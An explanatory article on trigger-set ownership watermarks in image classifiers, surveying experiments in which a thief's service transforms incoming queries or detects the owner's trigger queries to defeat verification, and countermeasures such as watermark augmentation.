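# How ownership watermarks in AI models are tested against changed queries

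## What an ownership watermark is and how it is checked

An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner of a machine-learning model trains into it to recognise copies later. For a few inputs that only the owner knows, the model gives answers that an independently trained model would be unlikely to give. The name comes from digital media, where a publisher hides a mark in a photograph or recording and later uses it to show where a copy came from. An ownership watermark identifies the model itself, unlike the marks that some generators leave in their text or pictures to identify the output. Researchers developed the method and its standard tests, mostly between 2017 and 2022, on image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "automobile".

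*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the kind of dispute the method is meant for. A company trains a model at great expense, marks it and offers it as an online service. Someone obtains the model file, by breaking into the company's server or with an insider's help, and opens a rival service that runs on the copy, perhaps after altering it. If the company grows suspicious, it cannot inspect the rival's parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), because the rival has every reason to refuse unless the case reaches a court. Like any customer, the company can only send pictures to the rival service and read the labels that come back, which researchers call black-box access. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) instead considers a customer who buys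 a model lawfully and then passes it on in breach of the licence, but the owner's position is much the same.

### The trigger set and the verification rule

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, write the scheme as three procedures.

1. **Generate.** The owner draws up a trigger set, W = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. Each xᵢ is a trigger query, and yᵢ is the answer that a marked model should give to it.
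2. **Mark.** The owner trains the model on the trigger set together with the ordinary training data, until it gives the answer yᵢ to each xᵢ and still does its normal job.
3. **Verify.** The owner sends the n trigger queries to the suspect model f and counts the expected answers.

The share of expected answers is the watermark success rate, or WSR:

WSR = (number of trigger queries for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

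The owner declares f a copy if WSR > τ, where τ is the verification threshold.

Marking works because large networks have more parameters than their task needs, which leaves room to memorise some odd examples. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images as a trigger set and gave each a randomly chosen class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added two of these images to every batch of training pictures. The marked network gave the chosen class for all 100 images, while an unmarked network did so for 7%. The marked network classified 93.81% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 93.42% for the unmarked one, so the watermark did not visibly reduce accuracy.

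A high WSR is good evidence only if the owner fixed the trigger set before seeing the suspect model. Anyone who holds a model can search for inputs that it happens to label in some chosen way and present them as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set in advance, which hides the queries and prevents the owner from changing them later. A thief who learns the queries when they are revealed can retrain the copy to answer them differently, so the basic version of the scheme needs a judge who keeps the trigger set secret. Their paper also sketches a protocol that lets the owner prove a match without revealing the queries.

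### An example with 100 queries and ten classes

Suppose the owner has 100 trigger queries and picked each expected answer at random from ten classes. An unmarked model that spreads its answers evenly will match about ten by luck. Guo and colleagues set the threshold τ at 20% for most of their CIFAR-10 tests, so the owner needs at least 21 matches. An exact copy scores 100. If the thief's changes make the copy miss 40 expected answers, it scores 60 and the claim still succeeds. If they make it miss 85, it scores 15 and the claim fails, even though 15 is more than luck gives on average.

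How often would the owner accuse an innocent party under this rule? Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, give a formula. Let ρ be the chance that a model gives the expected answer to any one trigger query, and let the owner tolerate at most Δ misses among N queries. The chance of a positive result is

Pr = Σ (from δ = 0 to Δ) C(N, δ) · ρ^(N−δ) · (1−ρ)^δ

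where C(N, δ) is the number of ways to choose δ queries out of N. With N = 100, ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 79 this comes to about 0.0008, or one unmarked model in roughly 1,200. The formula assumes that the answers are independent of one another. That is doubtful when the owner expects the same class for every query, because an unmarked model that leans towards that class could match many queries at once. This is one reason to set thresholds from measurements on unmarked models.

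### Four types of query

The experiments of Guo and colleagues use four types of trigger query, which come from three early schemes.

An **out-of-distribution (OOD) query** is an input unrelated to the model's task. For example, Adi and colleagues labeled one abstract picture in their trigger set "automobile". Such a picture has no correct class, so another model is unlikely to give it the label the owner chose.

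A **patch query** is a normal picture with a fixed visible pattern added. For example, the marked model should label a photograph of a cat with a white square in the top left corner as "dog". Guo and colleagues trace this type to *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which later papers usually cite under Zhang's name.

A **content query**, which comes from the same work, is a normal picture with something meaningful written over it. Guo and colleagues used the word "TEXT". This is similar to a patch, since a word that always has the same shape is also a fixed pattern. But Guo and Potkonjak point out that a logo or a coded message is useful because it ties the trigger set to a particular owner, which an arbitrary abstract picture does not.

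A **perturbation query** is a normal picture with a small, often invisible change. It comes from the "frontier stitching" scheme of Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, and it needs more explanation because the expected answer is the correct one. The method depends on the model's decision boundary, the frontier in the space of possible pictures at which its answer switches from one class to another. The owner starts with a trained model and moves pictures towards that boundary:

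x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the model's error on the picture x, and ∇ₓJ shows how the error changes with each pixel. The formula shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the error. Some pictures cross the boundary, such as a handwritten 2 that the network labelled a 9 after the change. Others, such as a 9 that the network still recognised, move near the boundary without crossing it. The owner collects equal numbers of both and trains the model further until it labels all of them correctly, which bends the boundary slightly around these points.

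An unmarked model will often get such queries right because it is a good classifier. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that it has a 50% chance of getting each query right. With 100 queries, they identify a model as a copy only if it makes fewer than 42 errors, which keeps the chance of a false claim under 5% if the assumption holds. Guo and colleagues likewise raise τ from 20% to 60% for perturbation queries on CIFAR-10. A WSR of 50% would therefore be high enough to support a claim based on abstract pictures, but not one based on perturbation queries.

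### One name, different pictures

These four names are not standard. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues proposed three ways to make a trigger set. The trade news site CIO Dive, relaying the company's account, listed them as meaningful content, irrelevant data samples and noise. Later papers call them "content", "unrelated" and "noise". *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey that also reruns many of the published attacks, keeps those three names, but its categories do not match those of Guo and colleagues.

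| Picture the owner sends | Name in Guo and colleagues | Name in Lukas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal picture moved towards the decision boundary | Perturbation | Frontier Stitching |
| Normal picture with a white square | Patch | Content |
| Normal picture with a word over it | Content | Content |
| Normal picture under a fixed layer of random noise | (none) | Noise |
| Picture from an unrelated collection, same expected answer for all | OOD | Unrelated |
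| Abstract picture, random expected answer for each | OOD | Adi |

"Content" is the most confusing term. Lukas and colleagues define it as any secret mask laid over pictures of one class. That definition would include a written word, but the mask they tested was a white square, so their "Content" results belong with the "Patch" results of Guo and colleagues.

Noise and perturbations both add something to every pixel of an image. A perturbation is small, and the owner computes it from the position of the model's boundary. The owner can choose noise without using the model, and in the tests of Lukas and colleagues it was strong enough to see.

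Other papers divide the field differently. Lee and colleagues have separate labels for "abstract" and "unrelated" pictures, both of which are OOD queries. Guo and Potkonjak use only two groups: finite collections of special pictures (including abstract images and perturbation queries) and patterns that the owner can add to any picture. Even Guo and colleagues list three types in their background section, with patch and content combined as "pattern-based". Because the labels differ, a reader comparing two results has to check what the pictures looked like.

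### What the owner sends and what the service changes

The owner chooses the type of query before training. The operator of the suspect service may alter each query when it arrives. If g is this alteration, called an input transformation, the owner measures how often f(g(xᵢ)) = yᵢ instead of how often f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. An operator who cannot tell the owner's queries from customers' queries has to apply g to all of them, which may lower the service's accuracy on ordinary queries.

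Similar terms are used for changes made by the owner and changes made by the service. In the survey by Lukas and colleagues, "Noise" is a watermark whose queries contain noise added by the owner, while "Input Noising" is an attack in which the service adds noise to every picture it receives. An experiment can combine the two, so that the model receives pictures with noise from both parties. "Perturbation" can also mean a small change to a picture by either party. Any result for an altered query depends on both the type of query and the transformation, and changing either can reverse the result.

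In early work, Guo and Potkonjak assumed in their threat model that nothing processes the owner's picture before it reaches the model, so their robustness results do not cover a service that blurs or compresses its inputs.

The service can also attempt query detection, in which it tries to identify the trigger queries and gives false answers only to those. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, the service returns a random label for any picture that looks suspicious and the model's usual answer for all others.

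### Measures with similar names

Papers use "success rate" for opposite things. Lukas and colleagues use it for the share of the owner's message that a suspect model reproduces, so a high rate is good for the owner. Guo and colleagues use it for their attack, and they base their claim of "very high success rates" on low WSRs. The table separates the main measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Whom a high value favours |
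|---|---|---|
| Watermark success rate (WSR) | Trigger queries that get the expected answer, as a share of those sent to one model | Owner |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that defeat the claim and leave a usable model, as a share of attacks tried | Thief |
| Identification rate | Marked models that pass verification, as a share of marked models tested | Owner |
| Query-detection accuracy | Queries that the service sorts correctly into trigger and normal | Thief |
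| Accuracy loss | Drop in accuracy on normal pictures that an attack causes | Owner |
| False-claim rate | Unmarked models that pass verification, as a share of unmarked models tested | Neither, since it discredits the watermark |

WSR has several names. Adi and colleagues report it as "trigger-set accuracy", Lee and colleagues as "trigger set recall", and Lukas and colleagues as "watermark accuracy". Watermark accuracy has to be read differently because Lukas and colleagues rescale it so that every scheme's threshold falls at 0.5. For the abstract-picture watermark on CIFAR-10, they measured a threshold of about 15%, so a rescaled value of 0.5 means about 15 matches in 100. Ten matches in 100, the number expected by chance, appear as 0.47.

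The identification rate can also stay at 100% when the WSR drops substantially, as long as the damage to the watermark stops short of the threshold. Le Merrer and colleagues call the identification rate the "extraction rate". In one experiment, they took marked networks that read handwritten digits and trained them further on 1,000 newly perturbed pictures. One network no longer gave the expected answer to 28 of 100 trigger queries on average, a WSR of about 72%, but the owner still identified every copy. Another failed on 37, and the owner identified 88% of the copies.

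Query-detection accuracy depends on the mix of queries. Lee and colleagues measured it on equal numbers of trigger and normal pictures, where guessing gives 50%. In real traffic, trigger queries would be rare, so a service that treated every query as normal would almost always be right without detecting any triggers.

A successful attack must remove the watermark without losing too much of the model's accuracy, since a thief could erase any watermark by wrecking the model. Lukas and colleagues call an attack successful only if it brings the WSR below the threshold and lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. They distinguish this loss from the embedding loss, which is the accuracy the owner gives up by adding the watermark.

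### Robustness and integrity

Most papers on ownership watermarks make claims about robustness, which means that the mark survives attempts to remove it. Lukas and colleagues pair robustness with integrity, which means that models trained without access to the owner's model do not carry the mark. Let E(T, M) be what the owner reads out of a model M with the secret key T, and let Δ be the share on which two readings agree. For a marked model M̂, an attack A, an unmarked model M₀ and a small number ε, the two conditions are:

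- Robustness: Δ(E(T, M̂), E(T, A(M̂))) ≥ 1 − ε
- Integrity: Δ(E(T, M̂), E(T, M₀)) ≤ ε

Robustness alone is trivial to achieve when the watermark carries no message beyond its own presence. The owner can use a test that always returns "this is my model". No attack can defeat this test, but it proves nothing because it gives the same result for every model.

Le Merrer and colleagues consider a trigger set of ordinary training pictures with their correct labels. A thief could make the copy fail this test only by making it less accurate, but every other good classifier would pass too. If the owner instead teaches the model arbitrary answers for pictures far from its decision boundary, the copy is easy to tell apart from other models, but the researchers argue that the model's accuracy will suffer. Their perturbation queries are a compromise between these two kinds of trigger set.

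In practice, improving one property tends to weaken the other. Guo and Potkonjak describe this tradeoff for visible patterns: a prominent one may trigger the expected answer in unrelated networks, while a faint one may disappear when a thief trains the copy further. The choice of threshold involves the same tradeoff. In the example with ten classes, the altered copy with 15 matches escaped detection because τ was 20%. Lowering τ to 10% would catch it, but by the same formula would also flag about 42% of unmarked models, exposing their makers to false accusations.

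Lukas and colleagues combine the two conditions in a game. The owner receives either an unmarked model or a copy that the thief has attacked, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is. The thief wins if the owner does no better than chance. A test that always returns "mine" is right only when the model is a copy, which is half the time, so the thief would win even without attacking the copy.

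## Experiments that alter every query before it reaches the model

The operator of a suspect service can resize, blur, compress or warp every incoming picture without knowing which ones come from the model's owner. Guo and colleagues (IJCAI 2021) ran the experiment that later papers on such transformations use as a baseline. They applied the same transformations to perturbation, patch, content and out-of-distribution (OOD) queries and counted how many still received the expected answer.

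Earlier attacks mostly changed the model itself, for example by training it further. Guo and colleagues considered these attacks impractical because some required the original training data and others required knowledge of which type of watermark the owner had used. An input transformation requires neither. The survey by Lukas and colleagues also includes several input transformations, alongside many attacks on the model.

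### Why trigger answers might break first

A model learns to recognise cats from thousands of cat pictures, but it learns the answer to an abstract picture from that one picture. Guo and colleagues argue that the memory of a trigger answer may be fragile because the answer has to differ from the picture's correct class. If so, there should be a transformation g with two properties:

- f(g(x)) = f(x) for most normal pictures x
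- f(g(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ for most trigger queries xᵢ

If the operator applied it, customers would notice little and the owner's claim would fail.

This argument does not apply to perturbation queries, whose expected answer is the correct class. They are vulnerable because they lie next to the decision boundary, where a small change can move a picture across it.

### How the comparison worked

Guo and colleagues trained networks of the common ResNet design on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each marked model had 100 trigger queries of one type and was trained until it gave all 100 expected answers. The verification threshold for perturbation queries was 60% on both datasets. For the other types, it was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100.

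Their own transformation, PST, consists mainly of small geometric distortions. It enlarges a picture from 32 to 160 pixels a side and lightly filters a random grid of rows and columns. It then shifts and warps the picture at random and shrinks it back. No pixel moves more than 15 pixels in the enlarged picture, which is about three pixels at the original size, or about a tenth of the width. A variant called ST leaves out the filtering.

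For comparison, Guo and colleagues borrowed five transformations from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to mislead a model. One reduces the number of colour levels, two are forms of JPEG compression, one replaces scattered pixels with their neighbours, and one is a Gaussian blur. These methods normally remove faint changes. To make them more likely to work on visible patterns, the researchers increased their strength until accuracy on normal pictures fell below 70% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.

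Guo and colleagues ran each test five times because several of the transformations are random. They reported the mean accuracy on normal pictures but the lowest of the five WSRs. Reporting the lowest WSR favours the attack, since an owner who sends the trigger set once will usually get more matches than in the worst of five runs. They write that average WSRs lead to the same conclusion.

### Results by query type

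The table gives the WSR for each type of query on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on normal pictures in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Transformation | Perturbation | Patch | Content | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (92) | 100 (93) | 100 (94) | 100 (92) |
| Fewer colour levels | 36 (45) | 100 (48) | 89 (48) | 11 (47) |
| JPEG compression, "Shield" version | 34 (67) | 100 (63) | 97 (61) | 11 (66) |
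| JPEG compression, "feature distillation" version | 61 (57) | 100 (59) | 53 (59) | 15 (55) |
| Pixel replacement | 47 (51) | 94 (56) | 80 (54) | 11 (53) |
| Gaussian blur | 46 (54) | 98 (66) | 6 (62) | 15 (66) |
| ST (geometric distortion, no filtering) | 46 (83) | 11 (86) | 11 (84) | 6 (83) |
| PST | 43 (82) | 9 (85) | 11 (84) | 6 (82) |
| *Verification threshold* | *60* | *20* | *20* | *20* |

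Patch queries kept a WSR of 94% to 100% under all five borrowed transformations, even when the model misclassified half of all normal pictures. Under PST, their WSR fell to 9%. A solid block of pixels is still a block after blurring or compression, but shifting and warping change its position and outline. Most of the drop comes from these geometric changes, since ST alone lowered the WSR to 11%.

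Content queries also carry a fixed pattern, but the blur that had little effect on patches reduced them to 6%, probably because the thin strokes of the letters in "TEXT" blend into the background in a picture 32 pixels wide. Testing only blurring would therefore suggest that patches are robust and written words are not, although both are weak against PST.

OOD queries failed under everything. Their WSR of 6% to 15% is close to what random guessing among ten classes would produce.

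The figures for perturbation queries need more careful interpretation, because any transformation that lowers the model's accuracy will also lower their WSR. When colour reduction cuts normal accuracy to 45%, a WSR of 36% is weak evidence about the watermark. The PST result is better evidence of a weakness specific to the watermark, because the model still classified 82% of normal pictures correctly but gave the expected answer to only 43% of trigger queries.

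On CIFAR-100, PST reduced normal accuracy from 73–75% to 68–69%. The WSR fell to 20% for perturbation and patch queries, 7% for content queries and zero for OOD queries, although 20% for patches is still above the 10% threshold. Guo and colleagues' own CIFAR-100 results contradict their claim that none of the borrowed transformations could affect patches. Pixel replacement lowered the patch WSR to 44% and one form of JPEG compression lowered it to 27%, but these settings also reduced normal accuracy to 24% and 33%, respectively.

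### Whether trigger answers really are more fragile

The patch results under the borrowed transformations are the reverse of what the fragility idea predicts, because the trigger answers outlasted the model's ability to classify normal pictures. More recent measurements point the same way. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, measured how much random noise a trigger tolerates before it stops working. They gradually increase the standard deviation σ of the noise ε until the model is undecided between the expected class and its strongest rival:

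f(x + ε)ₜ = max over j ≠ t of f(x + ε)ⱼ

Here f(x + ε)ₜ is the probability the model assigns to the expected class t. A larger σ at this point means a more tolerant trigger.

On a CIFAR-10 model, a trigger patch of 6 × 6 random pixels tolerated noise of σ = 0.357, while normal pictures tolerated only 0.067. A written word tolerated 0.351, pictures from an unrelated collection 0.270, and perturbation queries made with the method of Le Merrer and colleagues 0.224. The abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues tolerated much less noise, at 0.066.

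The comparison between patches and normal pictures may not be entirely fair, because elsewhere in the paper Qiu and colleagues calculate with noise that covers only the patch, whereas noise on a normal picture covers all of it. Even so, memorised answers do not seem to be fragile in general. A patch can still work under heavy noise yet fail when it moves by three pixels. Convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, learn to recognise an object in many positions because training pictures show it in many positions. If the owner always puts the patch in the same corner, nothing in the training teaches the network to recognise it elsewhere.

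### What further training adds

PST lowers the stolen model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 10 percentage points. To recover some of this loss, Guo and colleagues trained the model further on transformed pictures to adapt it to the distortion. This step requires the model file as well as control over incoming queries, but it doesn't require labelled data, because the marked model supplies the labels.

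Guo and colleagues used 25,000 pictures for training and made ten passes through them. In one version, the pictures came from the collection the model was originally trained on. In the other, the CIFAR-10 models trained on CIFAR-100 pictures, and the CIFAR-100 models on CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the pictures in this second version out-of-distribution, but both collections come from the same larger archive of tiny photographs, so the difference is mild.

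| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Normal accuracy | Perturbation WSR | Patch WSR | Content WSR | OOD WSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PST alone | 82–85% | 43% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Further training alone, CIFAR-100 pictures | 89–91% | 97% | 59% | 79% | 71% |
| PST with further training, CIFAR-100 pictures | 87–89% | 47% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| PST with further training, CIFAR-10 pictures | 89–91% | 34% | 1% | 5% | 4% |

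Further training without PST left every watermark above its threshold, in some cases well above. Combined with PST, it reduced the accuracy loss to 4 or 5 points with CIFAR-100 pictures and to 2 or 3 points with CIFAR-10 pictures. Its effect on the watermark was smaller and less consistent. For instance, the patch WSR fell from 9% to 3%, while the perturbation WSR rose from 43% to 47% with CIFAR-100 pictures. On CIFAR-100 models, adding further training had a larger effect on the patch WSR, which fell from 20% to between 3% and 5%.

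Guo and colleagues also found that using more pictures for further training made the model more accurate without restoring the patch watermark. Allowing larger geometric shifts removed watermarks more reliably but generally reduced accuracy more.

### Training the watermark on transformed queries

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues test a countermeasure they call watermark augmentation. If the model fails on shifted patches because it was not trained on any, the owner can add some to the training. The owner transforms the trigger queries at random strengths and trains the model to give the expected answer to the transformed versions as well. They tried three transformations in training and then tested each model against PST. On CIFAR-10 the WSRs were as follows:

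| Transformation used in training | Perturbation | Patch | Content | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Rotation | 85% | 23% | 15% | 73% |
| Horizontal shearing | 90% | 84% | 58% | 81% |
| PST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Training on PST also worked on CIFAR-100, with WSRs of 94% to 100%, but it requires the owner to guess which transformation the thief will use. The results for rotation and shearing are closer to a real dispute, in which the owner prepares for one kind of distortion and meets another. Training on rotation gave patch and content queries little protection, even though rotation and PST are both geometric changes. On CIFAR-100, patch and content queries had WSRs of 20% and 21% respectively after training on rotation, compared with 70% and 43% after training on shearing.

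Guo and colleagues describe the test as one against PST, and the normal accuracies on CIFAR-10, 79% to 86%, fall in the range for PST without further training. The table therefore probably leaves out their strongest attack. They acknowledge that they do not know how well an adaptive attack would work against an augmented watermark. In such an attack, the thief would look for a transformation that the owner had left out.

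### Larger pictures and changes of lighting

A shift of three pixels is large for a picture 32 pixels wide. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of DNN Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), first presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2022, repeated the comparison on larger pictures from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Shangwei Guo, the first author of the CIFAR experiment, was also an author of this one, and the team checked with the original authors that it had implemented PST correctly.

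The paper's own transformation changes the lighting. It estimates the shape of the scene and how light falls on it, then renders the picture again, including shadows, as if the light came from elsewhere. A limit on how much the lighting can change controls the strength of the transformation. The reasoning is similar to the earlier paper's. Normal pictures show objects in all kinds of light, so a model should cope with a new shadow on a face, but it has learned the trigger only as the owner drew it.

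For each type of query, the table covers eight ImageNet models, one for each combination of four network designs and two proportions of trigger queries in training. The pattern was written text, so queries that carry it are what Guo and colleagues call content queries.

| ImageNet | No transformation | Relighting | PST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content WSR | 91–93% | 55–68% | 34–67% |
| Perturbation WSR | 90–95% | 60–71% | 30–72% |
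| OOD WSR | 90–94% | 3–10% | 1–7% |
| Normal accuracy | 49–69% | 35–59% | 13–35% |

OOD queries are again the weakest, but the other results differ from those on CIFAR-10. There, PST reduced the WSR of content queries to 11% and lowered accuracy by 10 points. On ImageNet, it left their WSR at 34% or more and ruined the model. On CelebA, their WSR stayed at 75% to 80% under PST, while normal accuracy fell from about 85% to between 40% and 50%. Wang and colleagues describe this baseline in one place as a set of transformations and in another as a method that includes further training, so it is unclear whether the models had a chance to adapt. In either case, PST gave the thief a favourable trade-off on small pictures but not on large ones.

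Relighting was milder, but it still lowered normal accuracy on ImageNet by 8 to 19 points for these query types. In some tests on faces with perturbation queries, the loss was 28 to 35 points. To disrupt the written text more, the researchers added a step that locates a visible pattern and concentrates the relighting there. On CelebA with one network design, this lowered the content WSR from 50% to 33% and normal accuracy from 72% to 62%.

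Wang and colleagues measure success mainly by how far the WSR falls, so their average "attack success rate" of 56.5% on ImageNet does not mean that 56.5% of ownership claims failed. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 classes, so an unmarked model would almost never give an expected answer that was chosen arbitrarily. An owner who still gets the expected answer to 55% of content queries would therefore have a strong case under thresholds like those of Guo and colleagues. By that standard, relighting is a serious threat to OOD queries but a modest one to written text.

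They also tested a physical object in the scene, an emoji sticker, as the trigger, using a separate set of photographs. Relighting lowered the WSR only slightly, from 92–95% to 87–90%. Relighting and rescaling together lowered it to 25–35%, but also reduced normal accuracy from 90% to 50% or less.

### Three later designs and their own tests

Researchers have since designed triggers to withstand altered queries. Each new design is tested against a different list of transformations, so the most useful distinction is whether a transformation was used in training the model. The table gives the main results of three such papers.

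| Design and model | Transformation | WSR if absent from training | WSR if present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based trigger (2022), CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Horizontal flip | 97% | 97% |
| | JPEG, quality 80 | 87% | 96% |
| | JPEG, quality 60 | 35% | 71% |
| | JPEG, quality 40 | 3% | 7% |
| | Low-pass filter, width 12 | 82% | 83% |
| Plug-in network (2022), ImageNet, ResNet18 | Rotation, up to 20 degrees | 86% | Not tested |
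| | Scaling, factor 0.7 | 41% | Not tested |
| | Relighting | 94% | Not tested |
| ComMark (2025), CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Rotation | 99% | 100% |
| | Blur | 83% | 99% |
| | JPEG2000 compression | 83% | 95% |
| | WebP compression | 56% | 89% |

**Frequency-based triggers.** Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Liu, Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis*, put the trigger into selected frequencies, so that it spreads thinly over the whole picture:

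x̃ = F⁻¹(F(x) + λ · F(e))

F converts a picture into its frequencies and F⁻¹ converts it back. The pattern e occupies one frequency, and λ sets its strength. To choose the frequencies, the researchers disturb each one in turn and measure how many errors the unmarked model makes. They then use fairly low frequencies, since compression tends to discard the high ones, but skip those the model depends on most for its normal task.

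The expected answer is an extra class that no normal picture belongs to, so an independently trained ten-class model cannot give it by luck. But a thief who has the model file can see that the model has eleven outputs.

Liu and colleagues report normal accuracy next to each WSR, which shows how much the attack harms the model. Without preparation in training, JPEG compression at quality 60 cut the WSR to 35% and lowered normal accuracy from 91% to 84%. At quality 40, the watermark was practically gone and normal accuracy was still 76%. The low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, was much less useful to a thief. At a width of 12, the WSR was still 82% but normal accuracy had dropped to 74%. At a width of 8, the WSR was 23% and normal accuracy was 36%.

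Unlike watermark augmentation, their preparation left the trigger queries alone and added normal training pictures that had undergone the same transformation at the same setting. This doubled the WSR at JPEG quality 60 but did not preserve the watermark at quality 40. Flipping had no effect because the trigger pattern is symmetrical in the frequency domain. They did not test rotation, shearing or warping, so their results don't cover the geometric distortion that was so effective on CIFAR-10.

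**A separate network for the watermark.** Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, leave the owner's model unchanged and attach a small second network. The group overlaps with the one behind the relighting study. The second network learns to recognise particular backgrounds, and a trigger query is an ordinary object placed in front of one of them. For the classes that both networks share, the combined score is

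y = α · y(small network) + y(owner's model)

The small network should contribute almost nothing on normal pictures, but it overrides the owner's model on trigger queries. One ImageNet model gave the expected answer to 99.8% of queries with α = 1, but to only 35% with α = 0.75.

Training for this design included none of the transformations tested. Across six ImageNet models, the WSR was 71% to 88% under rotation of up to 20 degrees and 35% to 45% at a scaling factor of 0.7. One model kept a WSR of 74.5% under a Gaussian blur 19 pixels wide. Relighting lowered the WSR by only 4% to 14%, probably because a background fills much of the picture and is harder to disrupt than a small mark. The researchers name rotation and scaling as weaknesses and leave training against them to future work.

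They ran the same tests on a written-text watermark in a ResNet18 model. Rotation by 20 degrees left the text watermark with less than 14.3%, compared with 86% for the plug-in network. Scaling left the text with 91.3% and the plug-in network with 41%. The researchers explain that random scaling sometimes magnified the text, which made it easier to recognise. A blur 15 pixels wide left the text at 48.6%, compared with 6% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the letters were tiny. None of these tests covers the more direct response of finding the attached network inside the stolen file and detaching it.

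**Compression as the trigger.** Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, a paper accepted for a 2026 conference on multimedia retrieval, use no added pattern at all. The owner puts a picture through compression similar to JPEG, and the model learns to give one fixed answer to pictures that have undergone it. The compression divides each frequency value F by a step size Q, rounds the result and multiplies it back:

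F′ = round(F / Q) × Q

This removes small differences in fine detail. At the quality setting of 90 that they chose, people cannot see the change.

During training, half of the data in each pass also goes through one of ten simulated attacks, including cropping, rotation, noise, blur and two other compression formats. The full method kept a WSR of at least 88% against all ten on four picture collections. It had trained on these same transformations, so the result resembles the PST row for watermark augmentation. Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the simulated attacks, which is a more demanding test. On CIFAR-10, this version's WSR stayed above 98% after cropping, rotation, scaling and noise, but fell to about 83% after blur and JPEG2000 and to 56% after WebP. The lowest WebP figures on the other collections were 58% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on faces.

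This is the best published result here against geometric changes absent from the model's training. But the comparison gives only one average WSR for each transformation, without the transformation's strength or its effect on normal accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the 99% came from a rotation of 2 degrees or 20. The ten transformations also do not include the random warping in PST.

When the trigger is a form of compression, ordinary customers' pictures might set it off by accident. Yang and colleagues tested this by processing normal pictures in other ways and counting how often the marked model gave the trigger answer. On CIFAR-10, an unmarked model gives that answer about 9.5% of the time, because some pictures really belong to that class. Without the simulated attacks, the marked model gave it for 35% of pictures after JPEG2000 compression and 28% after WebP. With them, the figures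 were 14.5% and 19%. The JPEG-style compression used as the trigger produced the answer more than 99% of the time. Most photographs that people upload are already JPEG files, so an owner would need to know how often such files set off the watermark. The CIFAR-10 tests don't measure this, because the pictures come uncompressed.

### The cost of a more tolerant trigger

Watermark augmentation trains the model to respond to many versions of the trigger. Qiu and colleagues argue that this kind of tolerance is a weakness when the thief has the model file. The thief can search for any pattern that produces the trigger answer and then train the model to stop responding to it. The pattern does not have to match the owner's secret one, and a tolerant watermark gives the thief more patterns to find.

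Their method therefore makes the trigger narrower. During training, the model sees the exact patch with the expected answer and noisy copies of the patch with the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the noise the trigger tolerates from σ = 0.357 to 0.036. After Dehydra, a removal attack that reconstructs triggers, the narrower watermark had a WSR of 98.7%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary patch watermark.

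Narrowing the watermark makes it easier for a service to disrupt by adding noise to every query. With noise of σ = 0.05, the narrowed watermark's success rate (WSR) fell from 100% to 15%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell from 93% to 63%. Qiu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the noise also makes the thief's model much less useful. They chose the amount of narrowing so that the model fails on trigger and normal pictures at similar levels of noise.

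That balance holds for noise, which badly damages normal pictures, but geometric distortion on CIFAR-10 lowered the stolen model's accuracy by only 8 to 10 points, and by less after further training. An owner who narrows the trigger to protect it from reconstruction would need a separate test to check whether a shift of a few pixels now defeats it with less loss of accuracy than noise does.

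## Experiments that try to recognise the owner's queries

Blurring or warping every picture degrades the service for all customers to disturb a few queries from the owner. With query detection, a service leaves all pictures intact and gives false answers only to queries suspected of coming from the owner. The watermark stays in the model, but the owner can no longer verify it. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, call any attack that blocks verification without removing the mark "watermark invalidation". They use "watermark detection" for an attacker's search for the mark itself, usually to remove or replace it.

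### The first detector

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, built a detector to recognise the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues. The thief removes the last layer of the stolen model, so it outputs a list of features for each picture instead of a label. A small second network uses these features to tell photographs from abstract pictures. It trained on equal numbers of both, and each pass through the data took less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop. The detector was 93% to 96% accurate with five different ImageNet classifiers as the stolen model. The thief's service returns a random class for any picture the detector flags, because refusing to answer might make the owner suspicious.

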